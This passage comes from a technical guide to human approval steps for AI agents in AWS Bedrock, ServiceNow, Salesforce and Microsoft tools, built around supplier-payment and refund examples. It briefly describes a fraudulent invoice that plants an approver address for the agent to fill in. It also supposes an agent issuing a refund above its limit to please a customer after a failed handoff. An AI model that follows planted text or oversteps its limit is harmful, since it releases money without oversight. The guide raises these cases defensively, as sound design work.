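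The same handler has an optional trust mode that could remove the approval step for payments. When Jinno asked the agent to delete three files, one after another, and answered "t" for "trust" at the first request, the agent processed the other two without asking. With the session saved, the trust survived a restart. The handler records only the name of the trusted tool, so if a finance manager trusted `paySupplier` after checking one routine invoice, later payments in that session would go out without an approval request, whatever their amount or destination. AWS advises limiting trust to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and excluding high-risk operations or asking for confirmation again at set intervals. In Strands, a developer can mark a tool so that the handler asks for approval every time.

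### What existing customers of Agents Classic keep

Existing agents in Agents Classic keep their return of control and user confirmation settings, and customers can still update them. AWS has not planned an end date for the service, but it will not add new features. It froze the list of available models on 30 July 2026, so an agent that needs a newer model has to move to another service.

An AWS account can create new agents only if it had Bedrock Agents activity in the previous 12 months, and AWS makes no exceptions. The rule applies to each account separately. Many companies use several accounts, for example to separate finance from other departments, and an account without recent activity cannot create an agent even if another account in the company runs dozens.

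AWS estimates that moving a simple agent takes hours, and it offers a tool that inspects the existing agent and sets up its replacement in the harness. The application that handles approvals must also change to read a `toolUseId` instead of an `invocationId` and return a `toolResult` instead of `returnControlInvocationResults`. Approvals pending on the day of the switch need separate handling because their identifiers belong to sessions in the old service.

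## How ServiceNow supervises agents and requests approval

Bedrock customers have to build their own approval system, but ServiceNow already has one, because companies use its platform for IT, personnel and purchasing requests that need approval. It also has a newer mechanism for agents, supervised execution, which is easy to confuse with the older flow approvals. Supervised execution pauses an agent's tool until a person reviews it. A flow approval creates a record in the database table `sysapproval_approver`, and any ServiceNow process can wait for the decision on that record.

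| | Supervised execution | Flow approval |
|---|---|---|
| What waits | An agent's tool or run | A flow, ServiceNow's automated sequence of steps |
| Who answers | The user in the conversation, or a support user | The people and groups in the flow's approval rules |
| Where the question appears | The assistant's panel, or beside the record the agent is working on | The approver's list of pending approvals |
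| Where the answer is | The history of the agent's run | `sysapproval_approver` |

### Supervised execution on a tool

In AI Agent Studio, ServiceNow's application for building agents, anyone who adds a tool to an agent chooses the tool's execution mode. "Autonomous" lets the agent use the tool without asking. "Supervised" requires human approval before the tool acts, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025). The same choice applies to tools that order catalogue items or start a flow and, according to ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent*, to tools that change records.

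In a chat, the reviewer is usually the requester. *AI Agent tools*, a guide by ServiceNow employee Chen, describes the setting as a choice about whether the agent asks the user for permission. If the clerk tells the agent to pay the supplier and the payment tool is supervised, the question probably goes to the clerk. In that case, supervised execution only asks the clerk to confirm their own request, and nobody in finance checks the new bank account.

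ServiceNow sets the execution mode separately for each tool an agent uses, so two agents can share a payment tool that is supervised for one and autonomous for the other. In *AiAgent*, ServiceNow's reference for developers who define agents in code, the field `execution_mode` is in the table that links agents to tools. The field's values are `copilot`, the default, and `autopilot`. These almost certainly correspond to "Supervised" and "Autonomous", although the reference doesn't equate them. The sample agent in the reference sets all three of its tools to `autopilot`, including one that writes to the database, so a developer who copies it also overrides the default.

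ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* says that developers set the mode, supervised or autonomous, once for an entire agentic workflow, in which several agents work as a team. A company can use AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's product for overseeing AI systems, to find its autonomous tools. The product's comparison of autonomous and supervised systems now counts tools instead of workflows, according to ServiceNow's *New features and products in Zurich*.

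### Starting a supervised agent from a flow

A flow can start an agent through the "Use an AI agent" action. The maker selects the agent, writes its objective, lists the outputs it should return and chooses "Autonomous" or "Supervised" mode. In supervised mode, the assistant contacts the person in the "Support User" field, who reviews and authorises the agent's work (ServiceNow, *Use an AI agent action*, 2026). The reviewer can therefore be someone outside the conversation, such as the finance manager, if they meet the agent's access rules.

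ServiceNow doesn't state what happens if the field is empty. In the February 2026 version of the same page, ServiceNow's AI-generated summary describes the field as optional, but the field's own description doesn't, and the March summary no longer includes the word. If the field is empty, the run might fail, wait with nobody to answer, or send the question to another user. This matters most when the flow fills the field from a record, for example when it looks up an employee's manager and none is on file. The maker can add a check that stops the flow in that case.

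"Wait for completion" pauses the flow until the agent finishes and returns its outputs. With the option off, a later step could pay the supplier before the manager has answered the agent's question. In ServiceNow's example, an agent supplies details of how an incident was resolved, and the flow emails them after the support user responds. ServiceNow attributes this pause to supervised mode, so supervised mode may pause the flow by itself, but turning on "Wait for completion" avoids relying on that.

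Even if a flow waits for the agent, the action has no standard output for the reviewer's decision. Its "Agent Status" output is `success` when the agent runs and `failure` when it doesn't. An agent might run, receive a refusal and still return `success`, so a flow that checks only this status could pay an invoice the manager had refused. Putting a flow approval between the agent and the payment is safer.

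### Who can answer a waiting run

When an agentic workflow runs on a record, a card beside the record shows its progress and the person responsible for answering its questions. The field naming this person is "Supervised by" in ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* (2025) and "Owner" in the October 2026 version. Only this person can answer questions or approve actions, although others can read the questions. ServiceNow doesn't explain how the field relates to "Support User", but the two presumably name the same person when a flow starts the run.

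When the workflow pauses for an answer, the card's status changes to "Input needed" and an alert appears on screen. In a guide to the March 2026 release, samyukthare, a ServiceNow employee, presents these alerts as a way to avoid relying on email. The alerts suit a technician who has the record open, but a finance manager who rarely opens ServiceNow could easily miss the question.

Depending on the question, the owner can answer with text, a date, a choice, "approve" or "approve all". The guide doesn't define what "approve all" covers. If it covers every pending action in a run, one click could release the $18,400 payment along with the routine ones.

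### Interactive and non-interactive runs

In an interactive run, the agent can ask the user for help when it lacks information. For a non-interactive run, ServiceNow changes the model's prompt so that the agent tries to continue without asking for the missing information, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents capabilities* (2026). The user still sees the result, or a message if the run fails.

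ServiceNow stores this choice on the run's record in the `sn_aia_execution_plan` table, in a field also called "Execution Mode". This field is separate from the tool's execution mode, so a non-interactive run can presumably include a supervised tool, but ServiceNow doesn't document what happens in that case. A non-interactive agent doesn't contact the user at any "fallback" stage, where it would otherwise ask for missing information. An approval isn't a fallback in that sense, so the tool might still request one. But background runs are a main use of this mode, so there may be nobody to respond. The tool might then wait indefinitely, fail or, worst of all, run without approval.

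A company can safely test whether supervised execution protects non-interactive runs by using a supervised tool that only adds a line to a test record. If the line appears during a non-interactive run before anyone has approved it, supervised execution doesn't protect such runs.

It is also unclear who gets the question when an agent is triggered automatically. An agent can start when a record changes, when an email arrives or at a set time, and ServiceNow notes that no user is in conversation with the agent during such a run. For triggers based on records, the developer specifies a user for the run through a column of the record, a fixed name or a script. One of ServiceNow's samples uses the person assigned to an incident, with a fixed account as the fallback. That user may receive the approval question, but if the fallback account belongs to a program, no person will see it. The cards may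 not help either, because ServiceNow says the list shows the results of automatically triggered workflows once they are complete, so a run that is still waiting may be missing.

### The "Ask for Approval" action

A flow approval concerns a record, such as an incident, an order or a change request. The record's table must have a field for the approval state. When a flow reaches the "Ask for Approval" action, ServiceNow creates requests for the approvers and the flow waits. ServiceNow's *Ask for Approval action* (2026) lists five rules for combining their answers. With three finance managers as approvers, they would work like this:

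| Rule | What the approval needs |
|---|---|
| Anyone approves | One manager approves |
| All users approve | All three approve |
| All responded and anyone approves | All three answer and at least one approves |
| % of users approve | The chosen share approves, for example two managers at 60% |
| # of users approve | The chosen number approves |

The third rule requires everyone to answer but needs only one approval. If two managers refused the supplier payment, the third manager's approval would still satisfy the rule, unless the maker had added a rejection rule that stops the payment first. Rejection rules are separate from approval rules, and ServiceNow advises makers to include them so that the flow doesn't stay waiting. If there is only an approval rule and the answers don't satisfy it, the outcome is "cancelled".

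The maker can select approvers by name or group, or take them from a field in the record, and can let people add approvers by hand while the request is open. By default, ServiceNow creates requests even for users with inactive accounts, so that a flow keeps working after someone leaves. Under "All users approve", however, a request to a former employee could hold up a payment that everyone else has approved. A system property changes this default.

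The approval has seven possible states: not yet requested, requested, approved, rejected, cancelled, no longer required and skipped. The flow resumes when the answers satisfy a rule or a due date resolves the approval, and the state is available as an output. In ServiceNow's example, a technician is assigned to a high-priority incident, and the flow sends the technician's manager a request to confirm that the technician has the right skills and enough time. The work goes ahead if the manager approves, but the flow can reroute the incident if the manager rejects the request.

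As with Power Automate's approvals, a payment after this action should run only if the state is "approved".

ServiceNow doesn't support several approval requests for the same record in parallel branches of a flow, because nobody can predict which branch will finish first. If both the legal and finance departments must approve an invoice, the flow can request their approvals one after the other.

### Placing an agent's proposal behind a flow approval

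The simplest arrangement lets the agent request a payment but not make one. For the supplier payment, a company could build it in four steps:

1. The company creates a table for payment requests by extending ServiceNow's Task table, which already has an approval field.
2. It gives the agent a tool that creates a record in this table with the supplier, invoice, amount, date and account.
3. Each new record starts a flow, which uses "Ask for Approval" to consult the finance manager.
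4. If the state is "approved", the flow makes the payment with the values in the record. Otherwise, it tells the clerk that the payment didn't go ahead.

The agent's run can end after it creates the record on Thursday. The flow waits overnight, so the approval does not depend on the clerk's chat or the agent's execution mode. The agent also has no payment tool it could use to bypass the flow, as in the Copilot Studio design that keeps the payment system's credentials inside the flow.

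Makers can also give the agent a subflow (a flow that another process starts) as a tool. By default, the model fills in the subflow's inputs, but the maker can override a value or take it from another tool's output. The account number could then come directly from a lookup of the supplier's record, which prevents the model from miscopying it. The lookup would return the new account, so the manager would still need to know about the change.

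As of the release that Chen describes, an agent's tools can exchange only text, so a subflow used as a tool has to convert "18400" to a number before comparing it with the $10,000 limit. The link between the agent and the tool also has a timeout measured in seconds, and ServiceNow doesn't specify how it affects a subflow that is waiting for an approver. A subflow avoids this problem if it creates the payment request, returns "Submitted to finance" and lets another flow wait for the approval.

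When an invoice arrives and no clerk has made a request, the flow can start the agent. The agent runs in autonomous mode with "Wait for completion" on, matches the invoice to a purchase order and returns the payment details as outputs. The flow saves these details in a record and then requests approval.

### The Approval assistance agent

ServiceNow's Approval assistance agent shows people the approval requests assigned to them and can record their decisions. It works in Microsoft Teams and in ServiceNow Otto, the company's own assistant, which was called Now Assist until 2026. An approver asks for her pending approvals, looks at the details of one, and selects or types "Approve" or "Reject". If she rejects a request, she adds a comment with the reason (ServiceNow, *Platform Approval assistance AI agent*, 2025).

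The agent then carries out her decision and confirms the result. ServiceNow's *Approval assistance AI agent* (2026) lists a script called "Approval Processor" among the agent's tools. The agent also handles electronic signatures when a request needs one, and it can prepare a checklist from the company's knowledge articles, but the approver still chooses the action. When several requests are open, selecting the button on one of them is probably safer than typing "Approve", because the agent doesn't have to work out which request she means.

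An approver needs roles that let her read and approve requests, plus further roles for some kinds of record, such as change requests. The agent gets its list of requests from the `sysapproval_approver` table. Questions from supervised tools belong to the agent's run, and ServiceNow doesn't describe them as creating records in that table, so they probably don't appear in the list. A finance manager who checks only this list could answer every request in it while a supervised payment tool is still waiting for her approval.

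By default, neither third-party AI agents nor ServiceNow's "AI specialists" can use the Approval assistance agent, but an administrator can allow either. Leaving both settings off is safer for payments, because another agent with access to the approval tools might submit "Approve" without the manager seeing the request.

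## Handing over a conversation and approving an action in Agentforce

In ServiceNow's supervised execution and flow approvals, a person decides on an action that an agent has proposed. In Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, a person who takes over a conversation after a handoff, which Salesforce mostly calls "escalation", may have no proposed action to decide on. To have a person approve one action while the agent keeps the task, a company has to build a flow approval process, a separate part of Salesforce's platform.

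A refund shows the difference more clearly than the supplier payment does. Suppose an online shop lets its agent refund up to $100 without approval, and a customer wants her money back for a $240 coffee machine that arrived broken.

### What starts a handoff

An Agentforce agent works through topics, each a set of instructions and actions for one kind of request. In Agent Script, Salesforce's language for defining agents, a topic is called a "subagent". By default, when the customer writes "I need to talk to a human", the topic classifier selects the Escalation topic. A hidden action then starts an outbound Omni-Channel flow, an automated sequence that the company has set up to route the conversation to a person. Salesforce, which describes this mechanism for telephone agents, says the handoff skips the topic's own instructions, so the agent can't ask for an order number first.

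Salesforce calls the conditional form "dynamic escalation". To use it, a company sets the `canEscalate` field to true on the topic's record and writes the conditions into the topic's instructions. The instructions put the word "Escalation" in quotation marks because it is the name of the underlying action. In Salesforce's examples, the agent may escalate only after the customer has given an email address, or only after the agent has created a case, which is Salesforce's record of a customer's problem. The shop could require an order number in the same way.

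These conditions are instructions to a language model, which might not follow them every time. For a firmer condition, the company can use Agent Script to give the agent a tool based on `utils.escalate`, with a line that makes the tool available only when a variable has a certain value. In the example from Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, the variable records whether it is within business hours, and the agent doesn't have the tool outside those hours.

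A customer's consent does not always start a transfer. Orbe, a user of Salesforce's community forum, described an agent that finished its task and asked if it could transfer the customer. Answers such as "yes" and "ok" did not start the transfer, but "escalate" did. A reply on the forum attributed this to the lack of an explicit request. Another possible cause is that the custom topic did not have `canEscalate` turned on.

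Supervisors can start a handoff too. UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors* describes a screen, available since the Spring '25 release, where supervisors can read agents' conversations live and press "Transfer to Rep". The company can also give the agent an action that raises a flag for the supervisor, and refund requests are one suggested trigger. Raising the flag doesn't pause the agent. In one example, the agent flags a customer as frustrated about baggage fees, then processes her payment for a bag. If the shop's agent flagged the $240 request and had a tool for the refund, it could send the money before the supervisor had opened the conversation.

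### How Omni-Channel finds a representative

Omni-Channel is Salesforce's system for distributing work among service representatives and AI agents. Salesforce says it accounts for availability, capacity, priority and skills. Salesforce's *Create a Sample Outbound Flow for Agentforce Service Agents* explains that the administrator links the outbound flow to the agent during setup. The flow's "Route Work" action sends the conversation to a queue or another destination. For the coffee machine, the flow might choose the returns queue, and Omni-Channel would assign the chat to a representative with room for another conversation.

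New projects need Enhanced Omni-Channel because standard Omni-Channel reaches its end of life with the Summer '26 release, according to Salesforce's *Omni-Channel Developer Guide*. If customers write through another vendor's messaging system, that system receives the flow's identifier from Salesforce and has to call Salesforce back to run the flow, according to Salesforce's *Support Agentforce Service Agents*. A fault in the vendor's software could therefore stop the handoff.

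In asynchronous messaging, the representative can read the full conversation history. UnofficialSF points out that in a synchronous chat, a customer who loses the connection may have to repeat her question. A conditional handoff can add a verified email address or a case. The history would show the representative that the customer wants $240, but it doesn't contain a pending refund that the representative could release by pressing "approve".

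"Transfer to Rep" removes the AI agent from the conversation. Omni-Channel also assigns work to AI agents, so a company could probably build a flow that sends the customer back to one afterwards. That would be a new assignment, and the agent would have no paused refund to resume.

### When no representative is available

In a question-and-answer session on the Winter '26 release, Salesforce product managers explained that the agent doesn't come back once the outbound flow has called "Route Work". The customer waits in the queue. UnofficialSF's *Standard Omni-Channel End of Life* describes supervisors finding such conversations in the backlog, perhaps because the representatives are busy or the customer has left. To prevent this, the company can have the flow check the expected waiting time before it calls "Route Work".

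If the flow ends without calling "Route Work", the agent stays in the conversation, which Salesforce calls "escalation fallback". The messaging service notifies the agent that the escalation failed, and for one reply the agent can use only the Escalation topic. The company can write instructions there for handling the failure, such as apologising and offering to create a case. After that reply, the agent can use all its topics again, but Salesforce blocks further escalation for the rest of the session, so a customer who asks for a person just before the service centre opens can't reach one in the same session after it opens.

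The agent can therefore still issue a refund after a failed handoff if it has a refund tool. This is a risk if the shop has written its $100 limit only as an instruction to escalate larger refunds. When nobody is available, the agent can't follow that instruction, and the model might issue the refund to satisfy the customer. Putting the limit in the flow that issues refunds is safer, because the flow can look up the value of the order and reject anything above $100, whatever amount the model submits.

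A company can also use Salesforce's "Check Availability for Routing" action to check whether staff are available before the agent offers a transfer. This keeps the agent from promising a transfer it can't make, but the company has to maintain the same routing logic in two flows. Outside business hours, the agent can create a case and tell the customer the case number and when to expect a reply. The case is a request for staff to look into the problem, and doesn't contain a refund for them to approve or reject.

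The product managers said they had considered changing the block on repeated escalation. Salesforce's *Top Innovations in the Winter ’27 Release* gives the release's general availability date as 12 October 2026, so companies should test the fallback again after they upgrade.

### Who decides what in three cases

A flow approval process creates an Approval Submission to record the request and an Approval Work Item for the approver to act on. A handoff by itself doesn't create either one.

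| Case | Who decides what | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | The customer chooses to leave the agent, and nobody decides on a refund | The conversation and its routing |
| The refund exceeds the agent's limit, so the agent submits it for approval | A manager approves or rejects the $240 refund | The refund request, the Approval Submission and the Approval Work Item |
| The representative takes over and issues the refund | The representative decides on the refund and carries it out | The conversation and a refund in the representative's name |

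In the first case, the customer may not have mentioned the coffee machine yet. If the representative grants a refund ten minutes later, that is a separate decision.

The second case depends on the company's design, because a limit only stops the agent from issuing the refund alone. If the company has the agent hand over the conversation instead of submitting a request, the second case becomes the third.

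In the third case, the representative starts his own action instead of releasing the agent's. He might, for example, agree with the customer on $180 and a replacement part. His own refund limit applies, not the agent's. If that limit is $200, he has to submit the $240 refund for approval himself, and the approval record should name him as the requester. This case is the easiest to mistake for an approval because a person reads the conversation before any money moves, but a company that counted handoffs as approvals would overstate how often people had checked its agent's actions.

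### What the confirmation setting does

Each agent action has a confirmation setting, named `require_user_confirmation` in Agent Script and `isConfirmationRequired` in Salesforce's *GenAiFunction* developer reference. Salesforce says the setting is off by default. When it is on, the customer must confirm the action before the agent runs it, much as in Amazon Bedrock's user confirmation.

The setting can catch a misunderstanding, but it doesn't enforce the shop's $100 limit. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* doesn't specify whether the setting applies when the script runs an action directly instead of letting the model choose. A company that relies on confirmation should test that case.

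A user's confirmation also doesn't show that she is allowed to take the action. Agentforce Coworker, which can create and change customer records for users, checks a user's permissions only after she confirms the action, according to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*.

One example in Salesforce's documentation could mislead a developer looking for an approval step. If a variable named `approval_required` is true, the script moves the conversation to a subagent named `approval_workflow`. The move only changes the agent's instructions. Nobody receives an approval request unless the developer has given that subagent an action that submits one.

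### Building an approval for the refund

Salesforce introduced flow approval processes in Spring '25 as an alternative to its older approval processes. *Salesforce Flow Approval Processes* (Doroftei, updated April 2026) describes two types. A record-triggered process starts when someone creates or updates a record, and an autolaunched process starts when another process or a button calls it. Salesforce's tool for building flows lists both as "approval orchestration", and neither costs extra.

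With the record-triggered type, the shop could build its refund approval in five steps:

1. The shop creates a type of record for refund requests, with fields for the order, the amount, the reason and the status.
2. It gives the agent an action that runs a flow. The flow creates the record and returns "Submitted for approval".
3. The new record starts the approval process. An approval step assigns the request to a user, a group or a queue, and can lock the record.
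4. The approver answers by email, on the record's page or in Salesforce's Approvals app.
5. The process checks the answer and issues the refund only if it is "Approve".

The last step needs this check for the same reason as in Copilot Studio and ServiceNow. In Doroftei's example, the step after the manager's answer runs whether the manager approves or rejects, because it only copies the decision into a field.

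According to Salesforce's *Make Your Flows Agent-Ready*, an agent can't change Salesforce data without an action, so the shop can make the agent use this route by giving it no other action that pays more than $100.

Companies that still use the older approval processes can submit a record from a flow with the "Submit for Approval" action. It returns an identifier and a status, which can be "Approved", "Rejected", "Removed" or "Pending", according to Salesforce Time's *How to Use the Submit for Approval Action in Flow*. The status is normally "Pending" right after submission, so a flow that continued without waiting would issue the refund before the manager had read the request.

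The two kinds of process keep their histories in different places. When a company uses a flow approval process, the record's Approval History list stays empty and the work items appear in the "Approval Trace" component, which an administrator has to add to the page. Someone who checked only Approval History could wrongly conclude that nobody had approved the refund. Salesforce also has no single list of open requests from both kinds of process, according to UnofficialSF's *Efficient Approval Management with Salesforce Flow Approval Processes*, an article that promotes an add-on with such a list.

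### How the agent learns the result

In a Salesforce demonstration for the Summer '25 release, a customer finds a salesperson's first offer too expensive. A flow calls a pricing agent to propose a new amount, then sends the proposal to a manager for approval. Once she approves, the flow updates the sales record and emails the customer the new offer. The agent's work is finished before the manager answers, so the flow doesn't need to send it the decision.

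The shop's agent needs the manager's decision because the customer may return to the chat and ask about her refund. The action that submitted the refund request returned its result long before the manager answered, so the shop probably has to build its own way to deliver the decision. It can have the flow email the customer after the decision and give the agent an action that looks up the request's status. Because a flow can call an agent, an agent could also write that email, as in the Copilot Studio expense exercise.

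By default, an agent keeps an action's output for the whole session, so it might repeat "Pending" from an earlier status lookup after the manager has approved the refund. In Agent Script, a developer can make the lookup run every time the agent enters the relevant subagent, which replaces the old status with the current one.

Salesforce notifies the submitter of the outcome of an approval request by default. With the older "Submit for Approval" action, the submitter is the current user unless the developer names someone else. If the current user is the account the agent runs under, the notice may go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

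### When a handoff and an approval overlap

Suppose the agent submits a customer's $240 refund for approval at 4 p.m., and she asks for a human representative at 4:30 while the request is still pending. The representative can issue refunds of up to $300, so he issues hers himself. The handoff transferred the conversation, but nothing in Salesforce's description of it suggests that it also closes the approval request. If the manager approves the request the next morning, the process pays the customer a second time.

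The representative may not be able to settle the open request himself, because only an assigned approver can approve or reject a record, according to Salesforce's *Process Approvals*. The alternative is to recall the submission. Since Summer '25, Salesforce has let companies add their own steps to a recall, and *#SalesforceSummer25*, a short guide to the feature, explains that a recall cancels the running stage and the open work items. Whenever a representative takes over, the shop could have a flow find open refund requests and show them to him before he pays. The refund flow should also check whether the order already has a refund, in case he misses one.

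## Choosing who approves

In the refund example, the shop's rules sent the request to a manager. Many actions have several plausible approvers. A company can compare them by their authority to commit its money, their knowledge of the facts, their independence from the requester and their availability. For the $18,400 supplier payment, the candidates compare like this:

| Candidate | Authority | Knowledge | Independence from the clerk | Availability |
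|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk, as end user | Usually none above a set amount | Knows what she asked for | None | Already in the chat |
| The clerk's manager | Up to her own spending limit | Knows the clerk's work, perhaps not the supplier | Partial, since both want the bills paid | One person |
| The finance manager, as budget owner | Yes | Knows the budget, perhaps not the bank change | Good | One person |
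| The supplier-records team, as specialist queue | Over supplier data, perhaps not over spending | Can compare the accounts and phone the supplier | Good, unless the clerk is a member | Several people |
| The agent's owner | Over the agent, not the money | Knows how the agent works | Good, but wants the agent to succeed | Depends on support hours |

The clerk's manager is a convenient default approver because the company directory already links each employee to a manager, but the manager may not know how to recognise a false bank account. The agent's owner is better placed to decide whether the agent should have a payment tool than to judge a single invoice.

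The main danger in this payment is the new account, so the first approver should be someone on the supplier-records team who can phone the supplier on a number the company had before the change. The approver must not be the colleague who entered the new account on Tuesday, because that colleague would be checking their own work. The finance manager can then decide whether to spend the money. For a routine invoice with an unchanged account, the finance manager alone may be enough.

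AWS similarly recommends a single reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and external messages. Stricter approval can involve one reviewer, several reviewers, or an "out-of-band" check through a separate channel, such as a phone call.

### How each platform finds the approver

The simplest method is to name specific approvers. In Power Automate, the maker types one or more people into the "Assigned to" field, separated by semicolons. If a named finance manager changes jobs, requests keep going to her. Assigning requests to a group avoids this problem because the company can change the group's members without editing the flow. Power Automate, ServiceNow and Salesforce all accept groups as approvers.

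A lookup finds the approver from data about the request, and the result can depend on which field it starts from. The example in ServiceNow's description of "Ask for Approval" uses the manager of the person in the record's "Assigned to" field, while an older ServiceNow example uses the manager of the person in "Requested for". If the clerk requests the supplier payment and a colleague in another team is assigned to process it, the two lookups may return different managers.

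Salesforce's older approval processes use the submitter's manager by default, but an administrator can switch to the record owner's manager (*Approval Process*, 2016). In Power Automate, a flow can look up an employee's manager through the Office 365 Users service, which Microsoft lists among the requirements for its tutorial on approving holiday requests.

Flows can also compute the approver. For example, a flow could select the finance manager for payments up to $50,000 and add the finance director above that. In ServiceNow, a script can return a short text that contains both the approvers and the approval rule. Holenstein gives the form `ApprovesAnyU[...]`, which lets any one of the users whose identifiers are in the brackets approve. In a Salesforce flow approval process, a computed value must contain the approver's username, not their user ID, according to Salesforce Ben, a website for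 people who work with Salesforce. In a Copilot Studio multistage approval, the flow must pass any computed value through an input.

Oracle's business software has a ready-made "authority matrix" for this kind of rule. It combines conditions with the reporting hierarchy and employees' job levels, according to Oracle's *How Do I Route Tasks to My Approvers?* A company could use one to send larger payments to more senior approvers.

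On Amazon Bedrock, the customer's application chooses the approver. It might query the personnel system or a table of spending limits, then send the Step Functions request to the person it finds. When someone answers, the application has to check that the person who signed in is the one it chose, because the task token identifies the waiting workflow, not the approver.

### When the agent supplies the approver's name

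An approval step offers little protection if the agent can choose the approver. In Copilot Studio, this can happen by default. According to Microsoft, when a maker adds a flow to an agent as a tool, each of the flow's inputs is set to "Dynamically fill with AI". The agent then takes the value from the available context, such as the user's message, or asks the user for it.

Suppose the maker gives the payment flow an input called `approverEmail` and leaves the default on. The clerk could type "Dana in purchasing approves these", and the model might enter Dana's address. A fraudulent invoice could supply an address the same way, with a line such as "Payment approver: accounts@supplier.example". The platform might refuse an address outside the company, but that check would not catch Dana's, even if she has no authority over payments. Her "Approve" would then release the payment.

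AWS's advice to grade risk with fixed logic also applies to choosing the approver. The maker can leave the approver out of the flow's inputs and have the flow look up the name in a record that the agent can't change. If the flow needs the input for another reason, the maker can set it to "Custom value", which uses a fixed value, a variable or a formula instead of a value chosen by the model.

A manager lookup can have the same weakness. If the model fills in the requester's address and gets it wrong, the flow finds the wrong manager. The flow should take the address from the signed-in session instead. In ServiceNow, if the flow uses the "Requested for" field to look up the approver, the agent that creates the payment request must not be able to write to that field, because it could then choose whose manager receives the request.

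A user may still have a good reason to suggest an approver, such as knowing that the usual one is on holiday. The flow can accept the suggestion if it first checks the name against a list of people with authority over the payment.

### One approver or all of them

Standard approvals in Power Automate have the same two rules as Copilot Studio's manual stages, "First to respond" and "Everyone must approve". Under "Everyone must approve", a single rejection ends the wait, according to Microsoft's *Get started with approvals*. Power Automate also offers a sequential approval, which asks people one at a time in a set order. When the flow's maker defines custom responses, the flow can wait for one person or everyone to respond.

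The choice of rule can greatly change the risk. Suppose three finance managers review payments that the company ought to refuse, and each would wrongly approve such a payment with probability 0.3. If their mistakes are independent, these are the chances that a bad payment goes through:

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| The first to respond decides | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All three answer, and one approval is enough | 1 − 0.7³ | 0.657 |
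| At least two must approve | 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ | 0.216 |
| All three must approve | 0.3³ | 0.027 |

The 0.3 figure for "First to respond" assumes that the fastest manager is as careful as the others. If the managers who read least respond first, the chance is higher. The second rule in the table matches ServiceNow's "All responded and anyone approves". Without a rejection rule, it is worse than a single approver.

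The 0.027 figure assumes that the three managers err independently. But they read the same message, and if it omits the change of bank account, they will probably all miss it. Suppose 20% of bad payments arrive with a request so misleading that everyone approves, while for the other 80% each manager errs independently with probability 0.125. Each manager's overall error rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, but the chance that all three wrongly approve is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 0.202, more than seven times 0.027. If the managers always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 0.3, and the second and third approvers would add nothing.

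Adding people who read the same summary therefore reduces the risk less than the multiplication suggests. Giving the approvers different evidence helps more. If one person phones the supplier and another compares the invoice with the purchase order, a misleading message is less likely to fool both.

Requiring everyone's approval also blocks more legitimate payments. If each of the three managers refuses a legitimate invoice with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. A company might accept that risk for a payment to a new account, but probably not for its monthly electricity bill.

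### Groups, guests and repeated approvers in Microsoft's products

When a maker assigns an "Everyone must approve" request in Power Automate to a group, one member's response counts for the entire group, according to Microsoft. If the maker assigns the supplier payment to a group containing the three finance managers, any one of them can approve it, so the chance of a wrong approval is 0.3 even if their mistakes are independent. To require all three, the maker has to list them individually. Power Automate can also send Teams notifications for individually assigned approvals, but not for group approvals.

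Guest users, people from outside the company who have access to its Microsoft tenant, can cause similar surprises. According to Microsoft, a guest can't view or answer an approval by default without a valid Power Automate licence. If a guest hasn't accepted the invitation to the tenant, Power Automate drops them from the list of approvers and doesn't email them. For example, if the company lists two finance managers and an outside accountant whose invitation is pending, the payment needs two approvals instead of three under "Everyone must approve". If every approver is a pending guest, the flow can't create the approval and returns an error, which is inconvenient but safer because the failure is visible.

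According to Microsoft, a flow with a multistage approval fails if the same person is assigned to two stages. A maker can easily avoid this when entering fixed names, but a flow that looks up approvers may select the same person twice. For example, if the first stage goes to the clerk's manager and the second to the finance manager, the flow may work for clerks in purchasing but fail for clerks in finance, whose manager is the finance manager. The flow should compare the two names before starting the approval and, if they match, choose someone else for the second stage, because skipping that stage would lose the second opinion.

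An approver's response may also fail because the approver belongs to a different environment from the one that sent the request. To fix this, Microsoft says an administrator should add the person to the sending environment. A company that moves flows from a test environment to another should therefore test the approval again with real approvers after the move.

### Absence, delegation and queues

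In ServiceNow, a finance manager going on holiday can name another active user as her delegate and set the dates, without needing a special role. ServiceNow's *Delegate approvals and tasks to another user* describes separate boxes for approvals and notifications, and warns that the delegate doesn't receive approvals if she selects only the approvals box. The delegate also needs an approval role to answer in a Service Portal, one of ServiceNow's websites for employees. The manager could therefore go on holiday thinking she had arranged cover, while the supplier request waited for someone who couldn't see it or couldn't answer it.

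ServiceNow's *Exploring Granular Delegation* describes finer control over which tasks and approvals someone delegates. This lets the finance manager pass routine expense claims to an assistant and supplier payments to a colleague with the necessary authority.

In Power Automate, an approver can reassign a request she has received, but the requester can't, according to Microsoft's *How to*. If the approver is away, the flow's maker can cancel the request and change the approver in the flow, which then has to send a new request. Microsoft also offers business approval templates with an out-of-office feature that sends new requests to a chosen person between set dates, according to *Setup out of office and delegation*. Requests already in the approver's list when she turns the feature on probably stay there, so she should clear them before she leaves.

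Delegation can also send a request back to its requester. If the finance manager names the clerk as her delegate, the clerk could approve the supplier payment that the clerk herself asked the agent to make. The purchasing software SAP Ariba has an option called "Prevent Self-Approval Under Delegation" that blocks this, and *Why did I receive a delegatee approval error* describes the error that the requester then sees. ServiceNow's delegation instructions don't mention a similar check, so a company should test whether ServiceNow lets delegates approve their own requests.

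A queue reduces the need for delegation because several people can answer. In the accounting product Sage Intacct, delegation doesn't apply to group approvers, since the other members receive the notifications and can act, according to its *Approval delegation* page. But everyone in a queue may assume that someone else will deal with a difficult request. A queue can also include the requester. If the clerk belongs to the finance queue, the company needs a rule that stops her from answering her own request.

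Such exclusions have to leave somebody who can approve. In Workday, which is personnel and finance software, a company can exclude earlier approvers or the person the process concerns from a step. If this rules out everyone eligible, Workday skips the step and marks it "Not Required". In a small finance department, a rule meant to strengthen the approval could therefore remove it. When nobody else is left to approve a payment, sending the request to a named senior person is safer than skipping the step. Timeouts and escalation deal with the separate case of approvers who are available but don't answer.

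### Whose request it is

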